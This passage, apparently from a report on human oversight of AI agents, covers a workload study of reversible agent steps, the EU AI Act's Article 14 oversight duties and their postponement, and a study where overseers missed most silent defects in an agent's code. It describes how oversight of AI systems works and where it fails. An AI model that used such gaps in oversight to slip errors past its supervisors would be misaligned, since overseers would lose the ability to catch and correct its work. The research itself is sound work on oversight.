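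Making an agent's steps reversible might also reduce the supervisor's workload. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), people supervised an agent that operates a computer screen, with and without a system for verifying its steps and recovering from errors. They rated their NASA-TLX workload at 30 with the system and 39 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the six scales, only physical demand fell significantly. Perceived control improved most for being able to stop and redirect the agent.

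### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, intervene, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

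These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules do little to address whether people can realistically do what they require. Dissanayake's participants had most of the controls that Article 14 requires. They could inspect, test, change and reject the agent's code, and they knew that the automatic test was incomplete, yet they left 43 of 71 silent defects in place. A company could therefore give its overseers every control that Article 14 requires and still not know how many errors they catch, unless it planted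 errors and counted how many they found.
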